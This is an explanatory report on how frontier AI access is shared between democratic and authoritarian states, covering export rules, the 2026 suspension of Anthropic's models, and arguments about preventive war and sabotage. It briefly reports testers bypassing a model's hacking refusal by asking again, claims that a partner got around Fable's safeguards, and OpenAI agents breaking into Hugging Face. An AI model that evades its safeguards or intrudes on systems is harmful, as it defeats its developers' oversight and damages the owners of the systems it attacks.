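# Sharing frontier AI between democratic and authoritarian states: the options and their effects on stability

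## What does it mean to share frontier AI, and what makes a government legitimate?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At the end of 2026, these systems write software, do scientific research and find security flaws with little supervision, and a handful of companies in the United States and China build them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call these two countries producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states. This dependence showed in June 2026, when a US directive led one developer to withdraw its two strongest models worldwide, including from US allies. Who should have such systems, and on what terms, has become a question of foreign policy, as access to nuclear technology did after 1945.

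Computing power is very unevenly spread. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at that time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that count leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of what China actually has. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The two countries are much closer in the quality of their models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States leads China by a few months in research and by about nine to one in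 computing power.

Proposals for sharing frontier AI among states fall into three kinds. Equal distribution would give the major powers, or all states, systems of the same strength at the same time, in the hope that no state could expect to dominate the others by force. Under a democracies-first policy, democratic states would get and keep a lead, and share with others later or on conditions. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues for the infrastructure side of such a policy and says democracies have only a short time in which to pull ahead. A single custodian, national or international, would develop and hold the most powerful AI. Everyone else would receive some of the benefits, and perhaps a say in the custodian's decisions, but would have no comparable system.

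### The ladder of access

None of the three proposals specifies exactly what would be shared. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the possibilities into three kinds: the resources for building AI (chips, data, trained people, knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and a share of the money. The report is mainly about development in poorer countries, and its categories work well for that purpose. When the concern is war or repression, it is more useful to sort by control, meaning how much the recipient can do without the giver's permission and whether the giver can withdraw what it shared.

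| Form of access | What the recipient can do | What the giver can see | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and income | Use medicines, software or money that AI helped to produce, without touching the model | Where goods and payments go, at most | Future deliveries, yes; past ones, no |
| Monitored hosted access | Set tasks for a model on the developer's computers, within the developer's limits | Requests and answers | Yes, at once |
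| Private use on the recipient's hardware | Run a sealed copy unobserved, without reading or altering its weights | Almost nothing after delivery | No, though the giver can withhold repairs and newer versions |
| A copy of the weights | Run, alter, retrain and duplicate the model | Nothing | No |
| A vote over training and deployment | Help decide which systems exist and who may use them | Nothing new; the recipient now looks into the giver's project | By breaking or leaving the agreement |

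Hosted access can be broad or narrow. The developer can offer last year's model or this year's, block certain subjects, and limit how fast the model runs or how many copies work at once. The price can also exclude people without an explicit ban. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year of the standard ChatGPT subscription, at the January 2025 price of 20 dollars a month, cost at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries.

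Private use appeals to any government that does not want to send its secrets through a foreign company's servers. The developer encrypts the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the recipient runs the model on its own machines without being able to read them. Nobody knows how long this protection would hold against a state with physical control of the machines, and if it failed, the recipient would have the weights.

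A recipient who has a model's weights can use it without anyone's permission. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes the weights can no longer watch for misuse, repair weak safeguards, choose its users or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past this by asking again a few times. Defenders benefit from the same freedom. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

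Any state can already download strong open-weight models for free, so an offer of access to frontier AI is useful only to the extent that it provides something better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a larger gap in hacking skill, of six to seven months in October. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. All of these figures compare released models, so the gap between open-weight models and those that laboratories hold privately is probably longer.

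A copy of the weights also falls further behind the frontier over time. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days four weeks later, because nothing better had replaced it. A vote can cover systems that do not exist yet, which is why it belongs at the top of the ladder even though it doesn't let anyone run a model. But whoever has the data centers can ignore the result, and a partner without its own copy of the weights may be able to do little in response.

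### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

Benefit-sharing gives other states income, products or limited use of the AI, and leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged. Power-sharing gives them control, or capabilities that strengthen them against the giver, such as model weights, offensive military tools or a veto over deployment. Negotiators would care about the difference because a state that stops its own frontier program gives up a source of strength. Cheap medicines may look like poor compensation for that, especially if the other side could later stop sending them.

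In practice the two overlap. A recipient given enough money, irrevocably, can buy chips and hire engineers. A developer can revoke hosted access, but the recipient keeps what it has already gained. A ministry that has used a model to find flaws in a neighbor's power grid still knows those flaws after it loses access. It may also have collected enough of the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is called distillation.

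The number of copies of a model that a state can run matters as well as its form of access. Inference compute, the computing power that runs a trained model, limits how many copies can work at once, so two states with identical weights can be very unequal. In an example using Parrack's figures, China has one unit of computing power, the United States has nine, and their models are equally good. If China spends half its unit on research and the United States spends the same amount, the United States has 8.5 units left for everything else, seventeen times China's 0.5. A government with hosted access to a hundred thousand copies may be stronger, while that access lasts, than one that owns the weights but can run only a few hundred.

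A benefit can even reduce the recipient's power. Dennis and colleagues warn that strong states may use sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their own interests, which is easier when the giver can switch the service off. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* makes the sharper criticism that "sharing" may reproduce dependency and leave the distribution of power largely unchanged. The usual distinction between benefits and power also considers only power between states. Software that helps a police ministry read everyone's messages may leave the military balance unchanged, and so count as a mere benefit, while shifting a good deal of power from citizens to the ministry. Whether that is acceptable depends on what kind of government receives the software.

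### Legitimacy at home

Legitimacy is a government's right to rule, as distinct from its ability to rule. Philosophers disagree about where that right comes from, and which governments get access to frontier AI would depend on whose account is used.

The oldest modern answer is consent. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody comes under political power without agreeing to it. Hardly anyone has agreed, so A. John Simmons, who takes Locke's side, concluded in "Justification and Legitimacy" (1999) that few if any existing states are legitimate, though they may do much good. This test is useless for deciding which states to share AI with, since Norway and North Korea both fail it. Democratic authorization is a related but more workable test. On this view, which Thomas Christiano defends in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), a government may rule because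 its citizens had an equal say in choosing it and can remove it. A majority could still vote to persecute a minority, so Christiano, like most democratic theorists, limits what a majority may decide.

In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), Allen Buchanan argues that a government is legitimate if it does a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone under it, respects those rights while doing so, and did not take power by overthrowing a legitimate predecessor. This minimal standard of justice falls well short of requiring a fair society. But Buchanan adds that a country that can authorize its government democratically must do so, because otherwise some people rule over their equals without justification.

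John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) argues that liberal democracies should accept some societies unlike themselves, which Rawls called "decent" peoples, as equal members in good standing. A decent people has no aggressive aims. It secures a short list of human rights, including life, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience, and its officials sincerely believe that the law serves a common idea of justice. It need not hold elections if it consults the groups that make up the society and answers their dissent. "Outlaw states," which refuse to comply with a reasonable law of peoples, have no claim to equal standing. Critics such as Kok-Chor Tan reply that this view betrays dissenters inside decent societies, who want the same freedoms as anyone else.

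Theories of legitimacy disagree about a monarchy that attacks nobody, tolerates several religions, listens to its provinces and has never held an election. Rawls would consider it in good standing. Buchanan would say it falls short if it could democratize but will not. A strict consent theorist would call it illegitimate, and would say the same of a neighboring democracy. Real cases are less clear-cut, and democracy ratings, which score states by degrees, do not determine which theory to apply.

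None of these theories was designed to decide who should receive weapons or anything like them. Good standing in Rawls's society of peoples entitles a people to respect and fair dealing, but not obviously to a neighbor's most dangerous technology. Rawls thought that liberal peoples should keep some nuclear weapons for as long as outlaw states exist. The standard could therefore reasonably rise with each step up the ladder, so that a government might be fit to buy medical software but not to receive weights. A coup or a bad election can also end a government's legitimacy, and whoever comes next would still have a copy of the weights.

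### Reliability abroad

A government with a right to rule may still break its agreements, even though Rawls and Buchanan both make peaceful conduct toward outsiders part of a state's good standing. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, after a change of president, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The June 2026 withdrawal of AI models affected allies without warning. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere under the 1963 treaty and did not resume, but it also ran a vast secret germ-weapons program in breach of the 1972 convention. The same regime kept one agreement and broke the other, and one difference between the two cases was how easily outsiders could catch it cheating.

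Statistical studies disagree about whether democracies keep their alliance commitments better than other states. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely to violate them in wartime. A year later, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argued nearly the opposite, reasoning that elections keep replacing the people who made the promise. Anyone sharing AI with a government therefore has to find out separately what it would do to its own people with the system and whether it would keep the terms of the deal.

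### Stability

Stability, as a standard for judging the three proposals, means no war between great powers, no campaign of sabotage against rivals' data centers, chip factories or laboratories, and no irreversible domination by one state of the others. Domination is included because nobody outside the dominant state could correct its mistakes or resist its abuses, however good its government was at the start. Rivals who saw domination coming might also fight to prevent it, although once they were all disarmed, the dominant state would have little to fear from war or sabotage. A lead that others can close, such as the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb, does not by itself fail the test.

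Peace among equally armed dictatorships would meet all three conditions, but their citizens could still be worse off than before. The risk of repression therefore needs to be judged by a separate standard.

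## Who decides today which countries get the strongest AI?

No treaty or general law determines which countries may use the strongest AI. During 2026, the White House and the Commerce Department took over much of that decision for American models from the developers, and they have made it case by case. The developers of the strongest Chinese models mostly do not choose their users, because they publish the weights for anyone to download. The most systematic attempt to sort countries under a written rule was an American one that lasted from January to May 2025.

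### Three tiers of countries

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and the weights of the most capable closed models and put every country into one of three groups. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

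Eighteen close US partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. The Commerce Department would normally refuse orders from about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. Every other country could buy up to roughly 50,000 top-end chips through 2027, not counting small orders. A government could double that limit by signing a security agreement with the United States.

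The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country could still send such weights abroad, except to embargoed countries. Open-weight models were exempt, according to Thompson Hine, another law firm. The rule covered copies of the weights but not hosted access, so a customer in Poland or Kenya could keep using an American model over the internet.

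Every member of the top group was a democracy, but being a democracy did not guarantee a place in it. Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states, all democracies and NATO members, were in the middle group, on the same terms as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* describes the top group as countries "deemed low risk." Officials worried most about the risk that chips or weights would leak to China.

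On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. It complained, among other things, that the tiers had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The Commerce Department promised a replacement, according to the law firm WilmerHale. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a June 2026 analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, still described the government's position as not enforcing the old rule.

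### Chips for the Gulf and for China

Without tiers, the administration made separate deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. People in these countries cannot vote their rulers out. The department set conditions on how the buyers would guard and account for the chips, but none on how the two governments treat their citizens.

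Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions American-backed data centers on "democratic AI rails" in Norway and the UAE. The UAE is not a democracy, so in its case "democratic" can only refer to where the technology comes from.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, then about a generation old, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. It required an independent US laboratory to test the chips first and capped sales to China at half of a chip's sales to American customers. The H200 does about as many operations per second as the chip used to set the Diffusion Rule's ceiling of 50,000 chips. China could therefore be allowed to buy many more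 chips of this class than the previous administration had proposed allowing Portugal a year earlier.

The buyer's government can also block purchases. In September 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, China's internet regulator told large Chinese companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for their market, apparently to help domestic chipmakers. Some chips also move without anyone's approval. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, a June 2026 analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, urged the Commerce Department to close loopholes through which Chinese firms were still getting advanced American-designed chips.

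### The order of June 12, 2026

Until mid-2026, American developers decided for themselves who could use their models. In April, Anthropic judged its new model Mythos too good at finding security flaws for general release. It shared the model only with chosen partners, under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, in The Jerusalem Post, cites a company statement that the partners included power, water and health-care organizations and were in more than 15 countries. Foreign governments found it harder to get access. The European Union (EU) received an offer only in early June,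 after weeks of negotiation.

That month Anthropic also released two newer models. Fable 5 was available to the public and had filters that sent questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same system without some of those safeguards, and only invited partners could use it.

The government's policy at this point was voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2 asked developers to let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly barred mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) pointed out. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required one company to get a license.

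The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated the same day. The Council on Foreign Relations dates the order to June 13. Anthropic now needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. As a result, the EU lost access to Mythos days after being offered it.

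The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a company immediately, without prior public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had earlier used such letters to stop chip sales to China. They usually concern particular buyers, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, called this one's breadth unprecedented.

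The order was also new in applying to hosted access. Mayer Brown cites three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. It also cites a bill to change that, which was still before Congress. One legal ground for the order was the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but Canadian users needed a license just as Russian users did. One customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the order struck down.

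Accounts differ on why the administration acted. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations adds a second reported cause, unauthorized access to restricted models.

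Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to put the same controls on other models with comparable hacking skill, which is hard to explain on purely technical grounds. The administration had also been quarreling with Anthropic for months over limits the company wanted on military use of its AI, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. But OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request, so the government's concern was not limited to Anthropic.

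Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick loosened the order on June 26, when he exempted "certain trusted partners" of Mythos 5. Chatham House observed that all of them were American. Anthropic's own list had covered more than 15 countries. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. He said publicly that the two weeks of work had been meant to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). On the day the controls ended, the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

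### Allies at the G7 and NATO summits

The order came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met at Evian in France. On his way there, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters on June 14 that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). In Dublin he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). Earlier in June, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies.

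Britain asked for an exception, but *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the answer was "zero chance." Britain is among the closest allies of the United States, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host of the summit, had long wanted Europe to depend less on foreign technology. His government had begun requiring civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service, as Chan notes. But he still wanted the American models in the meantime and planned to push for European access to them at the summit, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

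At Evian, several governments talked, mainly with Lutnick, about a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected outsiders access to restricted American models. Diplomats could not yet say whether the partners would be countries or companies. A list of countries would require some judgment about governments, but a list of companies could include a well-run bank in a dictatorship and leave out a careless one in a democracy.

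About a dozen heads of technology companies joined leaders at the G7 for lunch on June 17. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum for testing. Nobody made a binding commitment, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Macron said he expected progress on broadening access within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

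Within weeks, an American decision widened access to one company's models. The question of access was still open when NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8. European allies wanted the new models to defend their networks, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the official program to barely mention the subject. Choosing countries by alliance membership would also have given different results from choosing them by whether they are democracies. Turkey, the summit's host, belongs to NATO, but the American watchdog Freedom House rates it "not free."

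### Approved customers and British testers

The government kept control over the most restricted models after it lifted the June order. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on CNBC reporting, says that by mid-July Anthropic and OpenAI needed White House approval for the lists of partners who could use their strongest hacking models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Either way, a foreign hospital or power company that wanted Mythos now needed approval from both Anthropic and the White House, and only Anthropic had a business reason to grant it.

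Anthropic's standing with the administration improved over the same months. Trump said in June that the company had "behaved very responsibly" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). By September 2, Lutnick considered it "back on the right side" (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*). These remarks suggest that users abroad depend on how well an American company gets on with its own government, though they don't prove that political favor decided any particular license. Foreign ministries can do little about that dependence.

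Later that September, the White House told American developers to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. By October 11 the administration had reversed the ban. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relying on *The Telegraph* and *The Guardian*, that AISI regained early access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after quiet lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Britain's type of government and its alliance with the United States had not changed in between. Narayan was about to announce stricter British rules on reporting AI-related security breaches, but Butcher credits the lobbying for the reversal. The ban was also an odd way to protect the models, since AISI looks for dangers in them before release.

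France made the next attempt at a common position, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Testing and warnings would help countries that depend on foreign models know what they are using, but they would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the government that ordered the cut-off did not sign.

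### Chinese open weights

A country that cannot get the American models it wants can turn to Chinese ones. On July 16, 2026, about two weeks after Fable 5 came back, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and scheduled the release of its weights for July 27. On July 23, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skill, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarize. In one test, the model had to complete 32 steps to get through a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

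The gap was wider on a harder test, which used 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, making the target run any code the attacker likes, while the most capable closed models did so for about twenty of the flaws. The testers had turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. For a government that cannot get Mythos, a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network on its own may still be worth having, for defense or for attack.

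The Chinese government has encouraged open release. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for support of open-source development, and China's chatbot rules cover services offered to the public inside the country, so they put few conditions on foreigners who download a model. In 2020 the government added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. It could restrict model weights in a similar way, but had not done so by November 4, 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban would leave countries that rely on open weights with aging copies, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that these countries are more exposed to politics than they tend to assume.

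Publishing weights involves no test of the recipient whatever. A democracy, a dictatorship and a criminal gang can all download the same file.

### What the decisions turned on

The type of government did not decide these cases. Britain, Canada and France lost Fable 5 in June, and the Gulf monarchies had no more trouble buying chips than Poland did. Alliance with the United States explains the top tier of the Diffusion Rule fairly well, although that tier left out much of NATO. It does not explain why Britain was refused outright in June or why British testers were banned in September.

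Security best matches the reasons officials gave, though they did not always mean the same thing by it. For chips, the Commerce Department asked whether the buyer would keep them safe. The June order depended on how well an American developer could prevent misuse, and the conditions for lifting it applied only to that developer, so no foreign government could have met them by improving its own laws or computer security. Commercial interest was the open motive for selling H200s to China, and probably one reason the June order ended so quickly, since a long ban would have hurt confidence in American AI.

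Officials almost never cited legitimacy as their criterion, but it may still have influenced them. They may find it easier to trust a democracy's promises about where its chips will go, so a country's regime type could affect how risky they judge it to be. The Diffusion Rule's top tier, which included only democracies, is consistent with this explanation, but the Gulf licenses don't fit it well.

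Clearer rules for American models may come. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for controlling frontier models, and Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish technical thresholds once it has identified them. Both ideas would help developers know which models need a license, but someone would still have to decide which countries should receive those models. Governments may prefer not to put that list in writing, partly because it can offend friendly countries. The Trump administration complained that the Diffusion Rule ranked dozens of them below eighteen others.

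## Why might unequal access to AI lead to war or sabotage?

When American allies lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, they complained and talked about building their own systems. A rival might respond with force. If Chinese leaders believed the United States would soon be so far ahead in AI that they could never again refuse its demands, they might attack while they still had a chance. This would be a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects to be weaker later. It could be anything from a quiet cyberattack on a data center to open war.

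### How a shift in power can rule out a deal

War destroys lives and property, so two governments can usually find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. If one side would win a disputed province with probability 0.7, a 70-30 split gives each side about what it could expect from a war, without the damage. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why governments fight anyway. One reason is that each has reason to bluff about its strength, so the other may offer too little. Another is that a government may be unable to bind itself to a deal it will later want to break, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

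Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is about to become much stronger would like to promise its rival a fair share of future benefits, but the rival can foresee that the state will want to break the promise once it is stronger. Better information does not solve such a commitment problem. Powell points to Britain in the late 1930s, which became less willing to satisfy Hitler's aims because it became more certain of what they were.

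The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two states, a leader and a laggard in AI, have to divide stakes worth 1 today and 3 in the future. If they fight today, the laggard has a 0.5 chance of winning the full 4, and it loses 0.2 from the fighting whether or not it wins. War today is therefore worth 4 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.8 to the laggard.

Suppose the leader's AI will soon cut the laggard's chance of winning a war to 0.1. A later war would then be worth only 3 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.1 to the laggard, so it can count on only that much from the future. Even if the leader gives up all of today's stakes, the laggard can count on only 1.1 in total, which is less than it would get by fighting now. The leader might sincerely promise more later, but nothing would force it to keep the promise.

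If the leader shares enough AI to keep the laggard's chance of winning at 0.4, a later war would be worth 3 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.0 to the laggard. It can then get up to 2.0 from peace, so a deal is possible. The threshold is a future chance of one third, at which peace and war now are both worth 1.8. Sharing helps only if the laggard keeps what it receives, because a leader that could switch the AI off could push the chance back down to 0.1.

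The example assumes that both sides know all the numbers, each acts as a single decision-maker, and a war settles matters for good. It also assumes that a war today would stop the shift, and that the leader, once ahead, will concede no more than it must. Powell's own condition relaxes the last assumption by assuming the leader can credibly promise everything it would gain by avoiding a later war. If the leader would also lose 0.2 from a war, the threshold then falls from one third to one fifth, but a laggard facing a drop to 0.1 still fights.

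The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. When power shifts slowly, the leader can compensate the laggard at each step, and no single step is worth a war. The same reasoning applies to sharing, which shifts power toward the laggard. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which states keep making concessions peacefully as long as each one changes the balance of power only slightly. Bargaining can break down when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, makes the recipient much stronger. Handing over a model's weights could have the same effect, so a leader that would sell chips gradually might refuse to share weights.

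### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want their government to race China to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the two premises behind this position but argues that they make racing dangerous. The premises are that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If both are true, China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to pursue it.

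American advocates have been open about their hopes. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic on an "eternal 1991," a lasting version of the West's position after the Soviet collapse. Even if Chinese planners took that phrase seriously, they might still avoid nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, suggests that China would be more likely to try limited strikes or cyberattacks on data centers, chip factories and laboratories.

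Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons why a rival might not attack a state that is racing to build superintelligence. First, the rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing either, and the state would have little need to hurry. Second, the project might stay secret, but its electricity use, chip deliveries and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Third, the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no spare time to make its system safe. Good security can also make an attack more likely, because a rival that cannot keep pace by stealing the technology has more reason to attack.

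Winning would also be dangerous. A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, and that is when its developers would find it hardest to control. Those who did control it would have a weapon stronger than any army, including their own country's, so even in a democracy, courts and legislatures might be unable to restrain them.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But a government that valued winning the race at 12 instead of 2 would race whatever it expected its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman's disagreement with those who favor racing is therefore largely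 about how bad winning would be, which the payoffs alone cannot settle.

Trust also depends on whether states can check what their rivals are building. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look different enough from civilian AI for inspectors to find it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes nearly the opposite view of AI in general. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable, and that inspections close enough to tell them apart would expose secrets. Events in 2026 fit their view better, since the restricted Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5 were the same underlying system.

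In The Manhattan Trap, Katzke and Futerman argue against a race for a decisive advantage, but say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without joining one. But a rival might not see the difference if the same companies and data centers served both purposes.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think rivals' fear of domination could keep the peace. Any state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should discourage it from trying. Rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb data centers if necessary.

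Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position. To make it safer, they recommend that governments agree on how retaliation would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside those centers. In the bargaining example, sabotage would be a less destructive substitute for war. The laggard would use it to keep its future chance of winning from falling, not to win everything.

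States have used force in this way against nuclear programs. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. But the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the attacks on them are weak evidence of what China or the United States would do to each other.

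Critics doubt that MAIM would work as nuclear deterrence does, because its red lines are unclear. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* both raise this objection. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody can point to the moment when an AI project becomes intolerable. The leading state could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, without ever giving its rival an obvious occasion to act.

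Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews this debate and offers a partial answer. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but the uncertainty still makes it more careful. Small attacks could also show where the limits are before anyone tries a large one. This works better if the leader recognizes them as attacks. A failed training run or a cut cable may look like an accident, and a saboteur who wants to avoid punishment has reason to keep it looking like one.

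Detection is difficult for the laggard too. Satellites can find a large data center, but Miles Brundage, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, doubts that outside signals alone can show whether its chips are doing civilian or military work. Spies might do better, but Delaney notes that even with good ones, China might have an accurate picture of American AI and still misjudge what it would lead to. By misjudging a project, the laggard could let a dangerous one go ahead or start a conflict over a harmless one.

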